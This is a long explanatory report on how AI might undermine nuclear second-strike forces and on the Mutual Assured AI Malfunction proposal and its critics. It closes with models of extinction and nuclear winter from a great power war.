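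A launcher's location quickly goes out of date, which limits an attacker in practice. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 30 minutes, the area would be nine times larger. If one warhead could destroy any launcher within 5 kilometres, the attacker would need at least four warheads to cover the smaller area and 36 to cover the larger one. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, and AI could help predict the route, but the defender could quadruple the area by driving twice as fast.

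Many of the defender's other options are cheap, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks, or hiding launchers in tunnels. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites, though this might start a war.

### Cutting the chain of command

An attacker might instead block the order to retaliate. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* warns that more accurate weapons and better sensors have made command networks in particular less likely to survive. AI might help find mobile command posts, but Winter-Levy considers cyber attacks the greatest uncertainty. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a warning system outright, but could use software flaws found by AI to confuse or delay it. Even a few minutes' delay could matter if missiles were about to arrive.

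The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, some of which use separate networks and different software. An attacker would probably need access to them for a long time, and a defender who discovered the intrusion might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real network, so it would have to build a model from incomplete intelligence and hope that the real system behaved the same way.

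Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate.

### Missile defence

Interceptors have to hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and a land-based missile from Russia or China would reach the United States in about 30 minutes. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys and predict the warheads' paths. But it would have to learn from data about a rival's decoys, and the rival could plant misleading signals in its missile tests.

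Cost has been just as serious a problem. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, which makes it much cheaper to overwhelm a defence than to build one. He argues that AI could do much of the engineering, testing and paperwork that make military equipment expensive, and imagines the interceptor's price falling to $100,000. That would be a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts only about a tenfold reduction in the cost of military hardware by the mid-2030s. The interceptor would then cost as much as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

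An imperfect defence would be more useful after a successful first strike. If only one submarine survived and fired 100 warheads, a defence that stopped 90% of them would let ten through. But a state could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean by itself, and a state could smuggle weapons into enemy territory before a war.

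### Faster planning

A disarming strike would require thousands of coordinated steps. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes an American project from the late 1980s that used early AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile launchers. A modern system could revise such plans continuously as the launchers moved.

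Faster planning would not make the weapons arrive sooner. Pimpale mentions submarine-launched missiles on a low path that could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, but that is long enough for a missile truck to move or for a government to launch its own missiles. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole attack, so a president would have to trust an untested plan to work the first time.

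### How much success an attacker would need

AI is more likely to help an attacker destroy most of an arsenal than all of it. Many academics think destroying most of it would change little, because even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons could devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Lieber and Press are closer to the second view. They recommended that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal, though they also thought the most powerful states could still protect their own forces.

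A leader who already expects a nuclear attack might accept much worse odds than one in peacetime. Suppose a full attack by the enemy would do 1,000 units of harm, and retaliation by even one surviving submarine would do just as much. If the enemy's only weapons are ten submarines and a first strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the expected harm from striking first is about 96 units. Waiting would be worse than that if the chance of an enemy attack were above roughly 10%. The chance is surely much lower in ordinary times, but a leader in a severe crisis might think it higher. AI could therefore make a first strike more tempting in a crisis even if the strike were still dangerous.

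### The danger of merely believing it

Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking enemy weapons only needs to seem capable to be destabilising. A rival cannot inspect the software, and the rival's generals have good reason to assume the worst. The state that owns the system might be unable to reassure them even if it did not intend to attack.

Russia may already have reacted in this way. Around 2000 it planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It later invested in the Sarmat, a large new silo-based missile, although the silo would probably not survive a first strike without extra defences. Geist and Lohn attribute the change partly to Russian fears that the United States could find the mobile missiles, and see it as a move towards firing during an attack instead of retaliating afterwards.

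Launch on warning means launching missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This protects silo-based missiles from a surprise attack, but it leaves very little time to discover a false alarm. In 1983, Petrov's superiors could have waited for ground radars to check the warning, but waiting is much harder for leaders who think their missiles will not survive.

A frightened state could instead disperse its weapons to make retaliation more certain, though launchers that drive faster and more often will have more accidents. It could also let local commanders decide when to fire, in case an attack killed the national leadership, but having more people who can fire makes an accidental war more likely. If each of 20 commanders had a one in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 2%.

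### Perimeter

Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. According to Geist and Lohn, the Soviets reportedly considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed the Dead Hand. It would have launched the surviving missiles after a first strike if it could not contact the political leadership.

The Soviet Union seems to have rejected this in favour of a system called Perimeter, which would automatically give field commanders the authority to launch, but a person would still have to decide. Popular accounts often treat the two designs as the same, and Winter-Levy describes Perimeter as a system meant to trigger retaliation automatically. Russian media say Perimeter still exists and uses some form of AI, though outsiders cannot easily check this.

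A system like Perimeter could make a crisis safer in one respect, because leaders who are confident of retaliation have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Survey experiments suggest that automation may make nuclear threats more credible. But Geist and Lohn point out that the automatic, overwhelming retaliation that best deters a surprise attack would be disastrous in a crisis, when forces are moving and mistakes are likely. A fully automatic system might mistake an accident or a broken communication link for a successful first strike, and there would be no officer like Petrov to question the alarm.

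### Why hiding may remain easier than finding

The same technology could help states hide their weapons. Geist and Lohn describe a 2017 workshop in which a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. A group that included a leading AI researcher disagreed, because most machine-learning systems are vulnerable to deliberately misleading data. Geist later argued that AI could improve deception enough to offset the gains from better surveillance, and that some of the search problems might be too hard even for extremely advanced AI, a somewhat stronger position than Winter-Levy's.

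Decoys show why the defender may have the advantage. Suppose ten submarines hide among 40 drones that sound exactly like them, and the attacker can follow only 20 of the 50. The chance that those 20 include all ten submarines is about one in 56,000. Real decoys would be less convincing, and AI might learn to recognise them, but the attacker would need to be almost certain that it had done so before striking.

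The defender also needs time to respond. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) knew of no AI breakthrough that could yet undermine American military superiority, but they worry that weapons programmes are too slow for the pace of AI. The United States began building the first of its new missile submarines in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and the Navy plans to use this class until late in the century. The three researchers, who work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommend preparing many different means of retaliation, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They acknowledge that this could start an arms race.

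A defender's warning time would depend on whether the breakthrough is in hardware or software. New satellites and interceptors would take years to build, and rivals could watch their construction. An advance in software that analyses existing data might remain secret, which could open what Winter-Levy calls a window of vulnerability before the other side knew anything had changed. Even then, the attacker's government would need time to test the system and decide whether to trust it.

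A state that noticed it was falling behind could build more weapons, but Pimpale expects a rival with a large AI lead to counter them for less than they cost to build. A treaty could limit surveillance satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, though the leading state would have little reason to sign it. The weaker state might therefore try to sabotage its rival's AI projects before the gap became too large.

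## Sabotage and deterrence in a race to superintelligence

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could deter any state from rushing to build superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang was then running Scale AI. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The case for it depends on how valuable a lead in AI would be.

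### Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

Many writers on the subject fear a "decisive strategic advantage". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the term to mean that a state could get its way by every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney) distinguishes this from an overwhelming advantage, which would also let a state win with almost no harm to itself. A country that was certain to defeat China but might lose a city would have only a decisive advantage, and it might prefer to leave China alone.

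The usual argument that a small lead could become decisive is that AI will help build better AI. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI systems lets them find a further 8% improvement, which leads to another 6.4%, and so on. The gains shrink each time and add up to 50%. But if the first 10% led to 12%, and that to 14.4%, progress would keep speeding up until something ran out, such as chips or electricity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. No one has seen this happen, so the survey mainly shows that many experts take the idea seriously.

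AI already speeds up some of the work, and Rendall and colleagues think the large role of coding agents in AI engineering today may be an early stage of this feedback. But faster coding doesn't speed up the other work. If coding took 40% of a research team's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the team would finish its projects only about 1.7 times as fast. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reserve the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. There is no public evidence yet of AI research that keeps accelerating without human researchers.

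The United States and China also seem close together in AI development. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that either country could gain a decisive lead, since they were probably only months apart. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model that cost far less to develop than its American competitors.

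A lead of a few months could still matter if research sped up. Suppose one state is three months ahead when automation makes its research ten times faster. In those three months it makes as much progress as it used to make in 30, so the gap in capability becomes enormous. But if the other state then automates its research and moves at the same speed, it reaches the same point three months later. The leader has only those three months to turn its better software into military power. It might have longer if it had many more chips than its rival, as the United States does now, because the rival's automated research would run more slowly.

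Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, expects this conversion to take years. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and in some fields long before others. Someone would still have to test each discovery and manufacture each weapon. The bargaining theorist James Fearon is also sceptical. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that states could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

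A lead of a few months therefore looks unlikely to be decisive unless research accelerates far more than it has so far and the leader can also build weapons very quickly. But governments may act on the fear of a decisive lead before anyone knows whether one is possible. Patell and Guest doubt that it is, but think the prospect could still tempt a rival to attack. Mazarr sees no sign that the American or Chinese government thinks this way yet. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expect a long contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

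### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that a government that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would fear that the rival would use it to dominate others or lose control of it. Either outcome would be a reason to disable the rival's project. If every government expected its own project to be disabled in this way, none would have much to gain from racing ahead.

The attacks would escalate gradually. Governments already spy on each other's AI companies. They could go on to covertly sabotage training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb the data centres or their power supply. Delaney adds that a government could assassinate leading researchers or secretly hire criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. At the extreme, it could explode a nuclear weapon high above the rival's territory so that the electromagnetic pulse wrecked electronics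 across a wide area.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of punishment, MAIM relies on the threat that rivals will make a superintelligence project fail. Suppose a project costs 100 and would be worth 500 if it succeeded, so that it is worth starting if its chance of success is above 20%. If rivals could stop nine such projects out of ten, it would lose 50 on average (0.1 × 500 − 100), and a sensible government would not start. The builder doesn't need to know who would carry out the sabotage, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker or on retaliation.

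The proposal includes several measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments would discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, and would begin with mild attacks as warnings. Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Over time, inspections would replace much of the spying. States would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them.

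To meet that last condition, a country would have to leave one of its most valuable industries partly undefended. This also conflicts with another part of the same strategy, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A company whose security is weak enough for a foreign intelligence service to sabotage its models may also be easier for others to steal from.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presented MAIM partly as a description of a standoff already taking shape, and partly as advice on how to make it safer. Hendrycks and Khoja support the description by pointing out that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to bury easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. These facts are good evidence that governments could sabotage each other's projects, but much weaker evidence that they intend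 to.

Delaney estimated how likely the description is to come true for the case where the United States leads and China considers sabotage. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and, if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, and changing each by ten percentage points would lower the result to 15% or raise it to 39%.

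### What a rival can see

MAIM requires each government to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm might matter more, as DeepSeek's R1 suggested. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to notice, and they would have to watch many laboratories at once. Spying creates another problem, because agents who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its technology too.

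If American analysts saw China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and mistook it for a bid for superintelligence, the United States might attack needlessly. If they missed a real bid, the United States might never get another chance to stop it. Arnold fears that this difference in consequences would push governments towards attacking early, and that each would then worry about the other doing the same.

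A simple calculation shows how strong that pressure could be. Suppose domination by a rival would do a state 100 units of harm, and an attack that was sure to stop the project would do it 10 units through retaliation and the risk of war. The state does better to attack whenever it thinks the project has more than a 10% chance of succeeding. Even if its estimates were accurate, nine out of ten projects attacked at that threshold would have failed anyway. A government that feared domination more would attack on even weaker evidence.

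Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. That could happen, but the threat also gives the builder a reason to hide its work. Arnold adds that some of the inspection tools in the original proposal do not exist yet. His objection seems strongest for advances in software. MAIM is more plausible if superintelligence turns out to need hundreds of thousands of chips, because a project of that size would be hard to conceal.

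### Where to draw the line

Critics also complain that nobody can say what would trigger an attack. A country can add chips and automate research a little at a time, so no single step seems worth a war, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable.

Hendrycks and Khoja name one trigger, a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. Delaney gives a similar example. No rule states exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever fire.

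These examples only partly answer the complaint. A government that orders a crippling cyberattack knows its act is hostile, but a company that automates another tenth of its research may regard this as ordinary business, and its government may not even know. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. If Abecassis is right, governments would have to draw the line much earlier, when the danger is less obvious and an attack is harder to justify.

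### Sabotage that only delays

In a RAND critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argue that MAIM might not deter a determined state. Such a state would lose its programme if it gave up superintelligence to avoid sabotage, and would lose little more if it went ahead and was sabotaged, so it might as well try.

A government building superintelligence would save money by stopping, but that may not matter much if it thinks its survival is at stake. Sabotage also has to keep succeeding. If each successful attack set a project back six months, one a year would roughly halve its speed. Stopping it completely would take two successful attacks every year against a rival that learned from each one.

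Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and it might choose safer methods if its rivals promised to attack only the most dangerous ones. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. They see MAIM as a way to gain some years to build a better system, so a delay is most of what they need. Whether the delay would be enough depends on how governments used it.

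*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr points out that a state might also reach superintelligence before anyone attacked, then use it to block the attack. Both possibilities give states a reason to build quickly and in secret.

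### From sabotage to war

The RAND critics consider the threat of physical attack hard to believe. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The attacker might not need to hit them all, since the largest training runs use a small number of sites. But even a strike with a few missiles would be the first by either country on the other's homeland, and the victim could not be sure that no more were coming.

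Rehman and his co-authors call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence, because they see the state trying to gain total dominance as the real aggressor. Their argument is reasonable if a government is seeking such dominance, but it would not persuade a government that believed it was building a tool for medicine and economic growth. War becomes more likely when each side thinks the other is the aggressor.

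Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the stabilizing logic of Cold War nuclear deterrence. The superpowers' second-strike capability removed most of the reason to fire first, but a MAIM attacker has to act before the rival succeeds. He and his colleagues feared that governments would watch each other with near-paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. They say they meant the nuclear comparison only to help readers understand the idea, and that the argument for MAIM rests on the features of AI. This defends them against the charge of a bad analogy, but they also lose the analogy's most reassuring part, because the long absence of nuclear war is little evidence that a system of preventive attacks would be safe. They suggest American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a closer comparison.

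### What states did about rivals' nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because Israel feared Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate. But Saddam Hussein greatly expanded a secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Some scholars think the raid prevented an Iraqi bomb in the 1980s. Others think the reactor was poorly suited to weapons work and that the attack made Iraq more determined to build a bomb.

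Israel had a clearer success in Syria in September 2007, when it bombed a reactor under construction. It did not admit the attack for more than ten years, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. Israel's silence made it easier for Syria's president not to retaliate, and Syria never rebuilt the reactor. This supports the claim that governments can sometimes keep sabotage from leading to war, particularly if both sides have a reason to stay quiet.

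Iran's nuclear programme has faced nearly every kind of attack on the MAIM ladder. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, may have wrecked about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and carried on. Assassins killed several of its nuclear scientists with guns and bombs. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing nuclear and military sites, and on 22 June American bombers struck three of the main nuclear facilities. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, then some at an American base in Qatar after giving warning. The fighting paused after twelve days.

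Even the attackers did not know how far the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme. Donald Trump said they had obliterated the sites, a leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The attack also made the programme harder to monitor, because Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In their September 2025 comparison, Hendrycks and Khoja described the American effort as "ongoing", which suggests that an attacker may have to strike repeatedly.

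An AI programme would be harder to destroy than a nuclear programme in one respect, because uranium is heavy and slow to replace, while anyone with a few hard drives can copy a trained model and store it elsewhere. Bombing a data centre would destroy the computers needed to train and run large numbers of AI systems, but the model and the researchers' knowledge might survive.

None of these targets had nuclear weapons, and all were much weaker than their attackers. The United States was far more cautious with larger countries. It was the only nuclear-armed state from 1945 until August 1949, and some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built its own bomb. President Truman's government chose not to. It had few bombs in the early years, the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in response, and many officials found an unprovoked attack morally repugnant. They also thought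 they had more time. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one a few weeks later.

Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the case for MAIM, finds hope in how the unstable American nuclear monopoly gave way to stable deterrence. But that monopoly ended because Soviet scientists, with help from spies, built their own bomb while the United States held back, not because anyone sabotaged it. The example fits a policy of letting rivals catch up at least as well as it fits MAIM.

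President Kennedy was very worried about a Chinese bomb. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow find out whether Khrushchev might accept or join action against China's nuclear sites, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Some American officials had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. A government that expected to lose its independence to a rival's superintelligence would have a stronger motive to attack.

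Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research. But they note that Kennedy risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also lead to an attack, because a few more strikes might seem a smaller step to governments already fighting.

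The nuclear record therefore supports the lower half of the MAIM ladder better than the upper half. States have covertly sabotaged each other's programmes without starting a war, and strong states have sometimes bombed weaker ones. But no great power has started a war with another to keep it from getting nuclear weapons, even though the target would have had no nuclear weapons to respond with. American aircraft bombed a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water for nuclear reactors in November 1943, to hold back Germany's nuclear programme, but the United States and Germany were already at war.

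### Racing, halting and building together

The main alternatives to MAIM make different demands on governments that do not trust each other.

| Approach | What each government has to believe | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Racing to win | It can win, avoid an attack and control what it builds | Whether its own AI is safe |
| MAIM | Its rival will answer sabotage with restraint | How close each project is to superintelligence |
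| Restraint and resilience | The leading state will keep its promises, or could not do much harm if it broke them | How AI is changing the balance of power |
| International halt | No other state could build superintelligence in secret | Chips, large training runs and research |
| Joint project | Its partners will share control and will not leave with the technology | The project itself, and whether anyone is competing with it |

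Racing needs the least cooperation. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence first. The best argument for racing is that a large lead gives the winner time to slow down and make its system safe, while a country that holds back might leave the future to a dictatorship. Rendall and colleagues reply that a country that races can lose, provoke a war or lose control of what it builds. They also think China does not yet seem bent on reaching superintelligence first, so an American sprint might create the competitor it was meant to beat. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that a state that believes, even wrongly, that it is losing may take extreme steps.

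Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Since neither would fully trust the promise, each would also disperse and protect its data centres, keep up in AI research and prepare its society for accidents and misuse. This resembles Frelinger and Mueller's advice on making the AI industry more resilient, and is almost the opposite of MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable. His plan would work best if superintelligence arrived gradually, as Mazarr expects. If one state suddenly moved far ahead, the same protections would make it harder for states that feared it to sabotage its project.

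Patell and Guest consider how the leading state could reassure the rest. A promise not to threaten other countries' survival faces the commitment problem. Suppose breaking the promise would do 50 units of damage to the United States' reputation, while an aggressive president would value world domination at 1,000 units. That president could make the promise, wait for superintelligence and then break it. A new government might also have different goals from the one that made the promise. The strongest assurances would make an attack very difficult or impossible, but most of these depend on technology that nobody has built. A simpler idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how AI models behave.

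Even partial reassurance could prevent a war, because rivals are already uncertain about the danger. Suppose China thought there was a 50% chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 40% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would use it to destroy the Chinese state. The total risk would be 10%. If American assurances reduced the last probability to 20%, the total risk would fall to 4%, which might no longer seem worth a preventive attack. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any rival with several doubts at once.

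Researchers at MIRI drafted an international agreement in 2025 that would stop the race. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, less than companies used for leading models in 2023. Governments would register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of that size would need about five years to reach the limit at 40% of its top speed, so a small hidden cluster would not be much use for training. The agreement would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier to hide.

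This draft assumes very little trust and relies on extensive verification instead. Inspectors could track chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Research would be much harder to police, since a new algorithm can fit in a notebook. If algorithms improved so much that 16 chips were enough to build something dangerous, the limit would have to fall. The drafters believed their plan would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. They also kept the threat of force in reserve against states that broke the rules or refused to join. Hendrycks and Khoja think any agreement needs such a threat, so the two camps are closer than they look. They disagree mainly about whether inspection should come before the threats or result from them.

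A milder plan would slow down only the most dangerous work. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests that the United States decide in advance how much automation of AI research would be too risky. If companies passed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources into safety or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The United States could do this alone, but might be reluctant if China kept going.

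In a joint project, rival states would build advanced AI together and forbid anyone to build it elsewhere. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single multinational consortium with the exclusive right to build advanced AI. If this worked, no state would fear that a rival would build it first. But the partners would still have to agree on who gave the system its instructions, and any of them could copy the technology and leave. They would also need most of the inspections that a halt requires, to make sure no one was running a second project.

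The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned the world's dangerous nuclear facilities, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto over punishments for violations. The talks failed, and within three years the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. A state with a clear lead in AI would face the same dispute over whether to share its technology before inspections began or only after they had proved reliable.

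## What a great power war could do to the long-term future: models of extinction, collapse and changed direction

A great power war could damage the long-term future by killing everyone, permanently destroying industrial civilisation, or setting the survivors on a much worse course. No past war has done any of these things to the whole world, so researchers break each outcome into steps and estimate the steps separately. They have detailed physical models of how nuclear war would affect climate and food, but they rely on judgement for most of the other steps.

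### Clare's causal model

In 2022 Stephen Clare published a model with three routes from great power tension to an existential catastrophe. Tension can make other dangers worse without any fighting, a war can ruin humanity's prospects directly, or a war can leave the survivors too weak to withstand a later hazard.

Even without a war, frightened governments might spend heavily on military research and invent something more destructive than a hydrogen bomb, and someone might then use it by mistake. Clare thought it more likely than not that such weapons would appear this century. If there was no war, he put the chance that they would be used at 5% to 30%, and the chance that their use would cause an existential catastrophe at 0.1% to 15%.

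The best-studied path to direct destruction is a nuclear war that causes food production to collapse. Luisa Rodriguez, whose research Clare used, had estimated about an 11% chance that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would cause a severe "nuclear winter". Clare lowered this to about 5% because scientists dispute the climate research behind it.

The last route is a war that kills most of humanity, followed by a pandemic or natural disaster that kills the rest. Clare estimated the chance of this at about 1 in 10,000 if a great power war occurred.

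The table shows one chain for each route, using Clare's 35% chance of a serious great power war before 2100 and the middle of his ranges. The figures marked with an asterisk are invented to complete the chains.

| Route | Chain | Chance before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tension without war | No war (65%) × new weapons (60%*) × use (17.5%) × catastrophe (7.55%) | 0.5% |
| Direct destruction | War (35%) × large nuclear exchange (20%*) × severe nuclear winter (5%) × extinction or permanent collapse (1%*) | 0.0035% |
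| War and another hazard | War (35%) × only a small remnant survives (1%*) × a later disaster kills the remnant (1%*) | 0.0035% |

New weapons used during a war could also destroy humanity's prospects. Clare put the probability that combatants would use them at 30% to 70%, and the probability that their use would lead to catastrophe at 0.5% to 25%. Using the midpoints of these ranges adds about 1.3 percentage points, for a total of nearly 2%. Clare's own total was 1% to 2%, and more than 99% of it came from weapons that do not yet exist.

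These ranges are so wide that, in the chain without a war, the lowest figures give a result 900 times smaller than the highest. Clare also left out the effect of tension on cooperation because he was too unsure of its size. The effect seems real, since Russia's delegation hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention in 2022, according to 80,000 Hours. But a divided world might sometimes be safer. If every country had copied the same bad policy during the Covid-19 pandemic, the outcome could have been worse.

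Several of the academics Clare consulted criticized the model for having no feedback loops, such as new weapons creating more tension, and for leaving out rogue states and regional wars that draw in great powers. Clare accepted much of this and expected some of his probabilities to change by a factor of ten. The model is more useful for showing which steps matter than for estimating the total risk.

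### Nuclear winter

Nuclear explosions over cities would start enormous fires. If the soot rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out, it could block sunlight for years. Harvests would then fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) simulated five wars between India and Pakistan and one much larger war with attacks on the United States, Russia, China and several American allies. They put a chosen amount of soot into a climate model, used the resulting weather as input to crop and fishery models, and calculated how many people each country could feed. The table shows four of the six wars.

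| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest war, farmland cooled by up to 1.5°C and the main crops produced 7% fewer calories over the first five years. In the largest, farmland cooled by almost 15°C and production fell by about 90%. Fishing could not fill the gap, because wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

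The famine figures depend heavily on how people respond. Xia and her colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, eat all their reserves in the first year, and divert half of their animal feed to people. With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, wasted none, and people ate all the crops now fed to animals. In the largest war, even these measures would not be enough. The researchers left out cold-tolerant crops and emergency foods such as seaweed, which could save many lives. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which could kill many people.

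The most important assumption is the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires themselves for a war between India and Pakistan. Their paper, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, 2018), reported that most of the soot stayed below the weather systems and that the cooling was brief and mainly affected the Arctic.

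*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares this result with an earlier one from university and civilian researchers, who had predicted a global nuclear winter. The two groups made different assumptions about the source of the soot and the kind of fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge and a powerful column of hot air carries the smoke upwards, whereas a line of fire that moves with the wind lifts smoke much less.

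Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind. They also said the simulation was too short and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which helps smoke rise. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team tested a range of fuel loads and argued that its wind of 2.4 metres per second was gentle enough for a firestorm. The team accepted that the effect of heat from clouds needed more work.

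The length of the simulation matters because soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and can keep rising for days. Smoke from the 2017 Canadian and 2019–20 Australian wildfires rose this way and stayed in the stratosphere for months. But forests burn differently from cities, and those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war Xia modelled.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies review requested by the US Congress, includes no new modelling and does not choose between the competing models. It finds that scientists understand the climate's response fairly well but know much less about how governments would use the weapons, how modern cities would burn and how societies would react. For example, a blast might put out some fires and start others, and nobody knows how well rubble would burn.

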